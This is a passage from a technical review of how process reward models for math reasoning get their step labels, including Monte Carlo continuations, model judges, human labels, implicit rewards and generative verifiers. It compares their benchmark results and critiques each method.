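With enough continuations, every step from which the model can reach the correct answer gets the label "correct". This fits Wang and colleagues' observation that their labels got worse with more than four continuations. On easy problems, the continuations from a valid step rarely all fail, so extra samples mostly add false positives.

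A stricter rule doesn't help either. If a step needs two successes out of eight, the wrong step passes only 50% of the time, but the valid one now fails 94% of the time. The soft label has the same problem, averaging 0.05 for the valid step and 0.20 for the wrong one. No cut-off can accept the valid step and reject the wrong one, because the completer is more likely to succeed from the wrong step.

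Luo and colleagues tried to limit such cases by sampling 32 solutions to each training question and dropping the questions that the policy never or always solved. But a question that the policy solves once in 32 attempts stays in. If its true success rate is 1 in 32, eight continuations from a valid opening step will all fail about 78% of the time.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, give an example of each kind of error from a PRM they trained on Monte Carlo labels. In one solution, a step correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23, but the PRM scores it only 40 out of 100. In another, which looks for the largest prime factor of 10,101, a step treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37, and the PRM scores the step 89. A continuation can still reach the right answer by factoring 481 later, which may be why the PRM learned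 to accept such steps. They chose these examples to illustrate the errors, so the examples don't show how common the errors are.

They also compared these labels with human ones, using seven Qwen models as completers to relabel steps from the PRM800K test data. The hard labels agreed with the human ones 64.6% to 66.5% of the time for the four models specialised in mathematics, and 61.0% to 63.1% for the three general models. Size made little difference, and a general model with 32 billion parameters did slightly worse than a mathematical one with 1.5 billion. Wang and colleagues had found that larger completers made better labels, but they used the easier problems in GSM8K. A stronger completer fails less often after a valid step but also recovers more often from a wrong one, so on harder problems the gains and losses in label accuracy may roughly cancel. Some of the disagreement also comes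 from the human ratings, because OpenAI told its labellers to mark down correct steps that the policy explained badly.

A Monte Carlo label therefore measures a step's value for one policy, not whether the step is valid. The measurement can be accurate, and it is useful for deciding whether to continue a partial solution.

### Human, judge and Monte Carlo labels compared

Zhang and colleagues found that this difference matters in practice when they built PRMs for Alibaba's Qwen team. They collected about 500,000 problems with known answers, sampled six to eight solutions to each, and labelled each step using eight continuations. The resulting PRM was much worse at finding errors than one trained on the smaller PRM800K. They then compared label sources more systematically by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from each.

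Two of the sources use the same 860,000 solutions. In one, the labels came from continuations, and in the other, a model judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read each solution and marked each step right or wrong. The ProcessBench columns give the F1 score for finding the first wrong step, and the last column gives average accuracy when the PRM chose among eight solutions.

| Source of labels | Samples | GSM8K part | MATH part | OlympiadBench part | Omni-MATH part | ProcessBench average | Best-of-8 |
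|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Continuations (Qwen) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels gave the best average on ProcessBench with less than a third as much data as the judge's labels or the Monte Carlo labels from Qwen continuations. All the human-labelled problems came from MATH, yet the PRM trained on them also did best on the two olympiad-level parts. The Qwen Monte Carlo labels gave the highest score on GSM8K but fell far behind on the olympiad problems, where continuations often miss the right answer after a valid step and reach it after a wrong one.

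On the OlympiadBench part, the PRM trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels passed only 41.3% of the sound solutions, while the judge-trained PRM passed 97.1%. One would expect this if many valid steps on hard problems had been labelled "wrong". But the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels passed 93.8% of the sound solutions and located just 7.4% of the errors. So the same labelling method can produce a PRM that is too strict or too lenient, and the comparison doesn't show what determines the outcome.

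The comparison between the judge's labels and those from Qwen's continuations is the cleanest because only the labels differ. OpenAI's selection of solutions with convincing errors may also explain part of the success of the PRM trained on human labels. The result is therefore good evidence for PRM800K as a dataset, but somewhat weaker evidence that human judgement alone adds ten points over the judge's.

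On best-of-8, the order of the three main label sources reverses, with Qwen's Monte Carlo labels first and human labels last. Best-of-N is scored on whether the chosen answer is right, which favors a PRM that has learned to predict success. But the three scores are within one point of each other, and all are below majority voting's 66.2%.

### Keeping only what two methods agree on

Zhang and colleagues' remedy was consensus filtering, which combines the two automatic methods by keeping a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels put the first error at the same step. If a continuation corrects "12 × 15 = 190" and reaches the right answer, the hard label for that step is "correct", but a competent judge marks it wrong, so they discard the solution. They also discard a solution if a valid step on a hard problem has no successful continuation, unless the judge mistakenly marks the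 same step as wrong.

About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained after filtering. On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on these did much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The differences on best-of-8 were again small.

Filtering probably has a drawback that these tests don't isolate. It keeps solutions whose errors both methods can locate, which are likely to be easier cases than the ones it discards. It removes subtle mistakes that the judge overlooks and the completer can't recover from, although a PRM may be most useful for mistakes of this kind.

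Zhang and colleagues built their released PRMs in the same way, and the smaller one scores 73.5 on ProcessBench. In their smaller experiment, filtered data only matched the judge's labels, which had given 46.5, so consensus filtering alone doesn't explain the higher score. A later experiment started from 3 million samples and kept 1.5 million, more than four times as many as in the smaller experiment. Xie and colleagues also give 1.5 million as the size of the smaller released PRM's training set. The extra data presumably explains much of the rise, though Zhang and colleagues didn't publish a breakdown.

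### Hard labels or soft labels

A soft label keeps more of the information in the continuations, which might make it work better, but the experimental results are mixed. Wang and colleagues saw no substantial difference between soft and hard labels. Luo and colleagues found that a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. A third method, which trained the PRM to prefer the better of two next steps, reached 64.2%. Luo and colleagues don't explain how they labelled the test steps. If they also used continuations for this, the test would favour a PRM that had learned to predict value.

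In *MM-PRM*, soft labels also led to higher final-answer accuracy than hard labels. When the PRM chose among 16 solutions by average step score, accuracy was 43.0% with soft labels and 34.4% with hard labels. The policy scored 33.9% without any selection, so the hard-label PRM barely improved on it. Choosing by the lowest step score instead narrowed the gap, with soft labels at 37.4% and hard labels at 36.8%.

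Zhang and colleagues got a different result. On their 3 million unfiltered samples, hard and soft labels performed about equally, but after consensus filtering, hard labels did substantially better on ProcessBench and best-of-8. They argue that a step is either correct or not, so giving a valid step a target of 0.4 because the problem is hard makes it more difficult for the PRM to separate good steps from bad. They add that eight continuations are too few to estimate a probability well.

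These results may be compatible. Neither *MM-PRM* nor Luo and colleagues used a judge to remove bad labels. In unfiltered data, a hard label is the same whether one continuation happened to recover from a wrong step or eight continuations succeeded easily, while a soft label records that the recovery was rare. Once a judge has confirmed the labels, a hard label comes close to showing whether a step is valid, and a soft label mostly adds information about how difficult the rest of the problem is. *MM-PRM* observes that a sound step in a hard problem may get a low score and gives this as a reason to avoid hard labels, but it also counts against reading soft labels as a measure of validity.

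For hard labels, Zhang and colleagues also tested how many of the eight continuations should have to succeed for a step to be labeled correct. Requiring only one success worked best, and the PRM got steadily worse on both tests as they raised the requirement. With their data, wrongly rejecting valid steps seems to have done more damage than accepting wrong steps that the continuation later corrected. This could change with completers that correct themselves more often.

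### Correcting noisy labels

Xie and colleagues try to repair the labels instead of filtering out whole solutions. They start with 128,000 solutions, containing about a million steps, and hard labels from eight continuations per step. A judge model with 7 billion parameters then checks whether each successful continuation explicitly revises or rejects the step being labelled. If it does, that continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the example of "12 × 15 = 190", the one continuation that corrected the product would count as a failure, and the hard label would change from 1 to 0.

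This is easier than judging the step directly, since the judge only has to notice that a later line corrects an earlier one. The judge can't catch a wrong step that the continuation neither uses nor corrects, or one whose effect a second error cancels.

Accuracy against the human labels in PRM800K rose for every completer. The largest gain, from 61.0% to 71.0%, was for a general-purpose completer with a larger judge. The gain was smaller, from 66.5% to 69.3%, for the completer and judge that produced the training data.

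The second stage deals with valid steps that have no successful continuation for the judge to read. Xie and colleagues train a PRM on the corrected labels and use it to score the same steps. If the score and label differ by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label, so a step labeled 0 that the PRM scores at 0.8 is relabeled 0.8. They then retrain the PRM and repeat, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 over three rounds.

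| Training of the 7-billion-parameter PRM | ProcessBench | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Monte Carlo labels | 30.4 | 71.5 |
| After correction by the judge | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| After correction and three rounds of relabelling | 57.4 | 75.9 |

(The separate accuracies that they report for the middle row give an F1 average of about 47, so the first stage may have helped more than the table suggests.)

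The final 57.4 is close to the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues obtained with human labels, but well below the 73.5 of their released PRM. The 57.4 may be slightly inflated, because some of the training problems came from PRM800K, which includes most of the MATH test set, and the description of the data doesn't mention removing problems that also appear in ProcessBench.

The best-of-8 results are less impressive when compared with simpler methods. Taking the policy's single most predictable solution, without a reward model, gave 72.7%, so the PRM trained on the original labels did worse than no reward model. Majority voting gave 75.8%, and the PRM matched it after two stages of correction with this 14-billion-parameter policy. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, the final PRM scored 65.4% and voting 66.3%.

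Relabelling with the PRM's own scores assumes that when score and label clearly disagree, the label is usually wrong. Xie and colleagues justify this by saying that little noise remains after the first stage. Yet they found that about 30% of the corrected labels still disagreed with human ones, even if some of that reflects how OpenAI's labellers rated badly explained steps. A network can average out roughly random errors, such as those from unlucky samples, but not errors that follow a pattern it can learn. If Monte Carlo labels regularly mark a certain kind of valid but difficult step as wrong, the PRM will learn to do the same, and relabelling won't correct those labels because the PRM's scores will agree with them.

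## Step rewards computed without labelling steps

Monte Carlo methods still label each step, but they use sampled continuations instead of human readers. Other methods compute a step reward without labelling steps. The reward can be how much the step changes the chance of success, the step's share of a reward learned from final answers, or a language model's estimate of where the first error lies. Only the last is meant to measure whether a step is valid.

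### Rewarding progress

In *Rewarding Progress* (2025), Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues reward a step for the change it makes in the probability of reaching the correct answer. They measure this probability under a separate policy, which they call the prover. If $q_t^{\mu}$ is the probability that the prover $\mu$ finishes correctly after step $t$, the progress made by that step is

$$A_t^{\mu} = q_t^{\mu} - q_{t-1}^{\mu}.$$

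A step that raises the prover's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5 gets a reward of +0.2, while one that lowers it from 0.6 to 0.55 gets −0.05, even though the second solution is still more likely to succeed than the first.

The difference matters in beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the best few after each step. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, the search holds two partial solutions, with values of 0.6 and 0.3, and samples three next steps for each. The steps change the first solution's value to 0.70, 0.55 or 0.50, and the second's to 0.50, 0.35 or 0.25. A search that keeps the two highest values keeps 0.70 and 0.55, which both extend the first solution, even though the second of these steps lowered its value from 0.6 to 0.55. The search drops the step that raised the second solution's value from 0.3 to 0.5, the largest gain of the six.

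Ranking partial solutions by progress alone would also work poorly, because progress doesn't measure how promising a solution already was. Setlur and colleagues therefore rank them by the policy's own value plus a fraction of the prover's progress. The fraction was 0.5 for their two smaller policies and 0.2 for the largest.

The progress of all the steps in a solution adds up to the final value minus the starting value. The final value is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so all correct solutions to a problem get the same total. If a solution contains the error "12 × 15 = 190" and later a correction, the value falls at the error and recovers at the correction.

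### Choosing the prover

The simplest prover would be the policy itself. But if the policy almost always fails, its value is near zero before and after nearly every step, so its progress is near zero. In reinforcement learning, the policy's own progress also adds nothing, because training on outcomes already favours steps that raise the policy's chance of success.

A very strong prover has the opposite problem. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with the equations 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49, whose solution is x = 1, y = 7. One possible step doubles the first equation and subtracts the second, which gives x immediately. Another wrongly derives 10x + 9y = 25 from the two equations. A strong prover discards the false equation, starts again and gets the right answer, so both steps score zero. A weaker prover that uses the false equation reaches the right answer only after the valid step,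 so the two steps get different scores.

Setlur and colleagues build provers by sampling $K$ solutions from the policy and keeping the best, so a larger $K$ gives a stronger prover. If the policy reaches a correct answer from a given step with probability $q$, the prover does so with probability $1-(1-q)^K$, provided that a correct solution is always kept when there is one. The table applies this formula to a step on a hard problem and a step on an easier one.

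| Policy's own value before and after the step | Progress with K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

A large K amplifies small differences on hard problems but removes the differences on easier ones. In experiments with the smallest policy, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32.

They also prove that an idealised training update improves the policy $\pi$ by at least an amount proportional to

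$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(A^{\mu})\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[A^{\mu}A^{\pi}\big].$$

The variance is large when the prover gives very different scores to the steps the policy might write next. The average product is negative when the prover tends to favour steps that reduce the policy's chance of success. The proof assumes all values are known exactly. The expression does not require the prover to be better than the policy. In the search experiments, a 9-billion-parameter prover helped a 27-billion-parameter policy more than a 27-billion-parameter prover did.

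### Gains in search, and what progress measures

Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH and used them as policies. Beam search with progress rewards was 8% to 10% more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM. It was also 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient, according to the paper's abstract and conclusion. One section gives 5 to 10 times for the same experiments, so the lower range is safer to quote.

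This comparison changes both the reward and the search method, so not all of the gain comes from progress. Two other results help separate the two effects. When the 9-billion-parameter policy wrote complete solutions and the progress-trained model only chose among them, accuracy was about 4% higher than with the ORM. Beam search guided by the policy's value alone needed eight times as much computation as beam search that also used progress. Progress therefore seems to help by itself, mostly by keeping a wider range of partial solutions in the search.

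The method requires no less labelling work than Monte Carlo labels. It needs reference answers, and Setlur and colleagues trained their reward models on over 300,000 prefixes per policy with about 20 continuations each, or about 6 million continuations per policy.

Progress also doesn't measure whether a step is valid. Setlur and colleagues don't intend it to, because they argue that a policy may need repetitive or "even incorrect steps" to discover an answer. Suppose a solution to 12 × 15 − 30 begins "12 × 15 = 10 × 18, because taking 2 from one factor and adding 3 to the other leaves the product unchanged". The rule is false, but the equation is true and makes the multiplication easy, so a weak prover's chance of success should rise. A valid but unhelpful step such as "12 × 15 = 13.5² − 1.5²" can get negative progress.

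### Reading step rewards off a model trained on answers

Sampling millions of continuations is unnecessary if a model trained on final-answer labels already contains step rewards. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, show how to build such a model. They use two language models that start out identical. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays fixed, while training changes the other, $\pi_\theta$. The reward for a solution $y$ is

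$$R(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. The reward is positive if the trained model is more likely than the reference model to write the solution. Training raises this reward for solutions with right answers and lowers it for solutions with wrong ones.

A language model's probability for a whole solution is the product of its probabilities for the steps, each given the steps before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the reward splits into one term per step:

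$$R(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t, \qquad u_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_t \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_t \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})}.$$

The term $u_t$ is the implicit reward for step $t$. If the trained model gives a step a probability of 0.20 and the reference model gives it 0.10, the step's reward is β log 2. If the trained model gives the next step 0.05 and the reference model gives it 0.20, that step's reward is −β log 4, and the two rewards sum to −β log 2.

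So far this is only bookkeeping. To show that the running total $U_t = u_1 + \dots + u_t$ says something about the future, let the reference model write an ending $z$ after step $t$. The reward of the completed solution then satisfies

$$e^{R/\beta} = e^{U_t/\beta}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}.$$

Averaged over endings drawn from the reference model, the last ratio is $\sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,\pi_\theta(z)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(z) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z) = 1$. Therefore

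$$U_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R/\beta}\big].$$

The running total is a kind of average of the rewards the possible endings would receive, weighted toward the high ones. It lies between their ordinary average, which corresponds to a soft Monte Carlo label, and their maximum, which corresponds to a hard label. The step reward $u_t$ is the change in this weighted average, so it resembles progress with the reference model as the prover.

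Yuan and colleagues argue that a score between the two Monte Carlo estimates can be more accurate than either, but this doesn't follow from the mathematics. The identity holds for any two language models, including untrained ones, because it relates step scores only to the learned reward for whole solutions. If that reward predicts success poorly, the step scores will too.

The scores also can't be read as probabilities of success. A model's probabilities add up to 1, so $\pi_\theta$ can't make all of the reference model's correct solutions much more likely at once. If the reference model solves a problem half the time, the average reward of its correct solutions is at most β log 2, or about 0.03 at the paper's setting of β = 0.05. Wrong solutions can get much lower rewards, so the scores can still rank solutions well.

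### How well implicit rewards choose solutions

Yuan and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to sample eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems, and checked the final answers. They trained implicit PRMs with four losses. Cross-entropy treats each solution separately, as right or wrong. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pairs a right solution with a wrong one and pushes their rewards apart. NCA also uses pairs, and KTO uses single solutions.

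The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems, averaged over three policies and over choices among 4, 16 and 64 solutions. A solution's score was its lowest step reward.

| Reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Implicit PRM, DPO | 50.4% |
| Implicit PRM, NCA | 49.4% |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | 48.4% |
| Implicit PRM, KTO | 45.7% |
| PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels for the same problems | 47.8% |
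| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own probabilities, without reward training | 45.8% |

Three of the four implicit PRMs beat the one trained on Monte Carlo labels, though the cross-entropy version did so by only 0.6 points. The KTO version did no better than the untrained model's probabilities. The saving in cost is more impressive. Collecting Monte Carlo labels and training on them took 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version needed. (The abstract describes this as a saving in training data, but the experiment measured computation.)

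The cross-entropy and KTO versions did worse than majority voting when used alone, but better when their scores were used to weight the votes. Training the DPO version further on Monte Carlo step labels barely changed its accuracy. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, since the labels were noisy and a different training method might have made better use of them.

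All of these tests check only whether final answers are right, so they don't show whether implicit rewards can locate errors. A step gets a high implicit reward if it has become more likely after training on successful solutions. This can happen because the step is valid or because successful solutions tend to share a format or phrasing. The scores may therefore be high for a false step that often appears in solutions with right answers, or low for a valid opening that usually leads to failure. They also don't show that the trained model is good at mathematics. When Yuan and colleagues had the DPO version solve the problems itself, it got 25.8% right, compared with 45.2% before training.

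### Break and repair probabilities

Progress and implicit rewards don't represent errors at all. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* introduces a model that does, and that can learn about them from final-answer labels. At each step it predicts a break probability $a_t$, the chance that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and a repair probability $b_t$, the chance that it fixes an earlier error. If $p_t$ is the probability that the solution has no unresolved error after step $t$, then

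$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-a_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,b_t, \qquad p_0 = 1.$$

Suppose the step "12 × 15 = 190" has a break probability of 0.9, so that $p_1 = 0.1$. If the next step is "No, 12 × 15 is 180", with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.8, then $p_2$ rises to about 0.82. The score describes the current state of the solution, so it can recover after a mistake is corrected, whereas under first-error labels it would stay low.

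A final-answer label applies only to the last $p_t$, but that value depends on every earlier break and repair, so training on the label adjusts the predictions for all the steps.

The full method also uses the human labels from a fifth of PRM800K, so it isn't free of step labels. The paper includes versions with only one kind of label:

| Labels | Best-of-N accuracy | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
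| Final answers only | 74.2% | 56.2 |
| Human step labels only | 72.0% | 58.3 |
| Both | 74.4% | 65.8 |

Final-answer labels were enough for choosing solutions, where step labels added only 0.2 points. Step labels helped more with finding errors, adding 9.6 points. Still, the model trained without them scored 56.2 at finding errors, which is high for such a model and close to the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from a different base model trained on all of PRM800K. This may be partly because a model judge had filtered the final-answer data to remove cases where doubtful reasoning led to a right answer.

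### Finding errors without labels or answers

Everything so far has required reference answers. Gadetsky and colleagues do without them by using a language model's opinion of where the first error might be. They take a solution and a candidate position $j$, write "+" after each step before $j$ and "−" after step $j$, and give the marked text to the model. The score of the candidate is

$$S(j) = \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^{+} + \mathbb{1}[j \le T]\,\log p_j^{-},$$

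where $p_t^{+}$ and $p_t^{-}$ are the model's probabilities for the two marks after step $t$, scaled to add up to 1. The case $j = T+1$ means that every step gets a "+".

Take the two false lines "12 × 15 = 190" and "190 − 30 = 150". Suppose the model gives "−" a probability of 0.7 after the first line. Suppose also that, with the first line marked "+", it gives "−" a probability of 0.6 after the second. Then the three candidates have these scores:

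| Candidate | Marks | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First error in line 1 | − | log 0.7 = −0.36 | 0.70 |
| First error in line 2 | + − | log 0.3 + log 0.6 = −1.71 | 0.18 |
| No error | + + | log 0.3 + log 0.4 = −2.12 | 0.12 |

For a single solution, this amounts to prompting the model for a verdict and reading the probabilities instead of the text. Gadetsky and colleagues describe their method as a form of model judging, to which they add joint scoring. They put about 13 marked solutions into one prompt, so the earlier solutions and their candidate marks serve as examples when the model predicts the later marks. A set of candidate positions scores high if the marks make sense together.

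A set of marks can get a high score without identifying any errors. If every solution has the same pattern of marks, such as all steps correct or an error in every first step, the model learns the pattern and assigns it a high probability. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when more than about three-quarters of the solutions in a prompt have one of these two patterns.

Reinforcement learning then trains a PRM to propose error positions with high joint scores. Another term in the objective rewards the PRM for staying uncertain, so that it doesn't settle too early on one position per solution. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is both the scoring model and the starting point for the PRM. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for a supervised PRM on the same data. Once trained, the PRM reads one solution at a time, as other PRMs do.

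### How close it comes to a supervised PRM

On ProcessBench, the unsupervised PRM found errors much better than the model it started from, but not as well as the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on human labels.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, judging each solution alone | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| Unsupervised PRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 | 48.4 |
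| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The last two rows aren't a controlled comparison, because one PRM started from a larger general model and the other from a smaller one specialised in mathematics. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a supervised version of their own PRM, but their ProcessBench tables don't include it. They concede that the unsupervised PRM may be worse than the best supervised ones at locating errors. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which estimates step labels from the final answer and corrects for the noise in these estimates, averages 53.0.

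On the Omni-MATH part, the unsupervised PRM located 34% of the errors and accepted only 48% of the error-free solutions, so it would be a poor filter for olympiad-level work.

Gadetsky and colleagues attribute the gain over the judge to joint scoring. But they also trained the PRM for 1,000 updates on mathematical solutions, while the judge had no extra training. Comparing this PRM with one trained on scores for single solutions would show how much joint scoring contributes.

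The unsupervised PRM matches its supervised counterpart in best-of-8, with average accuracies of 60.1% and 60.0% over three benchmarks. This is weak evidence of equal quality, because all ten PRMs in the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached 60.6% and RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B reached 60.0%, even though the first scores 73.5 on ProcessBench and the second, according to Sun and colleagues, scores 28.4. The unsupervised PRM helped most clearly when a weak policy made many attempts. With 256 solutions from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, tree search guided by this PRM was 6.9 points more accurate than majority voting. The benefit shrank with larger policies, and tree search sometimes worsened results.

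Unlike progress or an implicit reward, the unsupervised PRM's score estimates whether a step is valid. It doesn't depend on whether the step helps, so a competent scoring model should mark the false rule about 10 × 18 as wrong and 13.5² − 1.5² as correct. But the estimate comes from a single language model, and joint scoring checks only whether that model's labels are consistent with each other. If the model consistently treats a false rule as valid, it will mark the rule "+" in every solution, and the method has no reference answers that could reveal the error. The training data also depended partly on human judgements. The solutions came from PRM800K without their labels, but OpenAI had chosen most of them with the help of a PRM trained on human labels.

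## Model judges and formal proof checkers as labellers

A language model can label steps by reading them and judging each one. This takes far less computation than sampling continuations, and some versions don't need a reference answer. But a PRM trained on these labels also learns the judge's consistent mistakes. Planners and proof assistants avoid this problem because they determine each label exactly, but they only work on reasoning written in a formal language.

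### What a judge reads and writes

A model judge is usually a general language model with grading instructions. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) gives its judge a problem and a solution divided into numbered steps. It instructs the judge to analyse each step as if grading a student's work, and to end each analysis with "correct" or "incorrect". There is no partial credit, and an omission makes a step incorrect. The judge's last line is a Yes or No for the whole solution. Because the verdicts use fixed phrases, a program can extract them as labels.

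In one of the prompt's worked examples, a student calculates how much to invest at 7% a year, compounded quarterly, to have $60,000 after five years. The first three steps correctly arrive at 60,000 ÷ 1.0175²⁰. Step 4 gives 1.0175²⁰ as about 1.4191, and the sample analysis recomputes it as 1.4148 and marks the step incorrect. A judge following this example has to do the calculation itself, so it can make the same kind of arithmetic error as the student.

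*R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the judge assess one step at a time, showing it only the problem and the steps up to that point. The judge must review the earlier steps, explain what the current step does, trace where its numbers come from, and check its consistency and calculations. This is closer to a test of local validity than showing the judge the whole solution, which includes the final answer. But it needs a separate analysis for every step.

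Software can also read the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" after its analysis, instead of the word it outputs. This gives a graded score, and averaging the score over several analyses makes it depend less on any one of them.

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 52.2 as a judge on ProcessBench in Rahman and colleagues' comparison, but 37.2 in Gadetsky and colleagues' tests. The difference presumably comes from the prompt and from how the researchers sampled and read the verdicts, so a judge's score depends on the whole procedure and not only on the model.

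### Reward models that write out a check

Generative PRMs write an analysis before giving a score, whereas classifiers only output scores. A model judge also writes an analysis first, but generative PRMs are trained for this task. Their training examples usually come from a stronger model, and researchers need a way to discard the bad ones.

She and her colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct write four analyses for each PRM800K case and used the human labels as a filter, keeping only analyses whose verdict matched. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 289,000 of these, then trained it to prefer analyses with the right verdict over analyses of the same step with the wrong one. The filter checks only the verdict, which has two possible values, so an analysis can pass by luck or with faulty reasoning.

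In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used continuations to make initial step labels for the MATH training problems. They counted a step as correct if the success rate after it was at least 80% of the rate before it. If "12 × 15 = 190" lowers the rate from 0.9 to 0.3, the step is labelled incorrect, although it would count as correct under the usual hard label. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, then analysed each step and wrote a short Python program to check it. The researchers ran the program and gave the model its output before the model judged the step. Consensus filtering, which discarded solutions where the model's verdicts disagreed with the continuation labels, removed about 51% of the solutions and left 23,000 examples.

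| Model | Written checks per step | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | none | 56.5 |
| R-PRM-7B, before preference training | 10 | 65.2 |
| R-PRM-7B, after preference training | 10 | 70.4 |
| PRM trained on GenPRM's labels without the analyses | none | 60.0 |
| GenPRM-7B | 1 | 75.2 |
| GenPRM-7B | 8 | 80.5 |
| QwQ-32B, prompted as a judge | not applicable | 83.7 |

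(She and colleagues print 58.5 for the first model, but the four scores in their own table average 56.5.)

The fourth and fifth rows are the clearest evidence that writing a check helps, because both PRMs learned from the same labels. Most of the gain comes from the analysis in words. With eight checks per step, a version trained only on written analyses scored 78.8, and the full version with code scored 80.5. The full version still scored 79.9 when it wrote programs that were not run. The last row shows that the model that supplied GenPRM's training analyses is better at finding errors than GenPRM-7B, so much of the effect of training was to transfer that ability to a smaller model.

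Preference training made R-PRM more accurate but also stricter. On the Omni-MATH subset, the share of errors it located rose from 40.1% to 55.5%, while the share of error-free solutions it accepted fell from 75.5% to 65.6%. The classifier trained on PRM800K accepted 86.1% of the error-free solutions.

She et al. give an example in which a written check catches an omission. The problem asks for the smallest two-digit prime that does not give another prime when its digits are reversed. The solution mentions 19 but never reverses it, then reverses 23 to get 32 and concludes that the answer is 23. The correct answer is 19, because 91 is 7 × 13. Two classifiers scored the step about 23 at 0.99 and 0.86, while R-PRM scored it at 0.05, and its written check identified the failure to properly check smaller primes. What the step says about 23 and 32 is true, so a model that checks only the current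 line could easily pass it.

*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) suggests that generative PRMs can also learn from very few labels. It introduces ThinkPRM, which starts from models that already reason at length. The 14-billion-parameter version, trained on 8,000 step labels or 1,000 synthetic examples, did better on ProcessBench than classifiers trained on about 100 times as much data. Much of this is probably due to the base model's existing ability to reason, which leaves it less to learn from the labels.

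Written checks take a lot of computation. A classifier scores a ten-step solution in one pass, whereas R-PRM in its default setting writes 100 analyses. Going from two analyses per step to four raised its ProcessBench score from 62.8 to 67.6. For someone who only wants right answers, it may be better to use the computation to sample more solutions. On a set of competition problems, Zhao and colleagues found that sampling more solutions and taking a majority vote worked better when computation was limited, and that GenPRM's checks were worth using only when much more was available.

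### Labels from votes, without reference answers

Rahman and colleagues labelled steps without the human labels that R-PRM depends on or the reference answers that GenPRM depends on. They sampled eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems and had Qwen3-32B judge every solution 16 times. They used the majority verdict on each step as its label. From the 16 written judgements, they picked one that agreed with the majority on every step to use for training.

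They compared this with several other ways of using the judge. The table gives ProcessBench scores for PRMs that all started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

| Source of the training labels | PRM writes only verdicts | PRM also writes analyses |
|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One judgement, which the judge then criticises and revises | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Majority vote on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
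| Majority vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Judge that knows the reference answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Voting on each step gave better labels than showing the judge the answer. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to bias: a judge shown the answer tends to pass flawed steps when the solution ends correctly and to fault sound ones when it doesn't. This bias may exist, but the table doesn't show that seeing the answer makes labels worse overall. The judge shown the answer appears to have made one judgement per solution, and its labels were better than those from one judgement without the answer. A fairer test would also take 16 votes from the judge shown the answer.

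The PRMs that wrote analyses did worse in every row, which conflicts with the results for R-PRM and GenPRM. One limitation Rahman and colleagues list is that their PRMs did not start from reasoning models, so the analyses may have introduced about as many errors as they caught. R-PRM's base model wasn't a reasoning model either, but R-PRM averages ten analyses per step.

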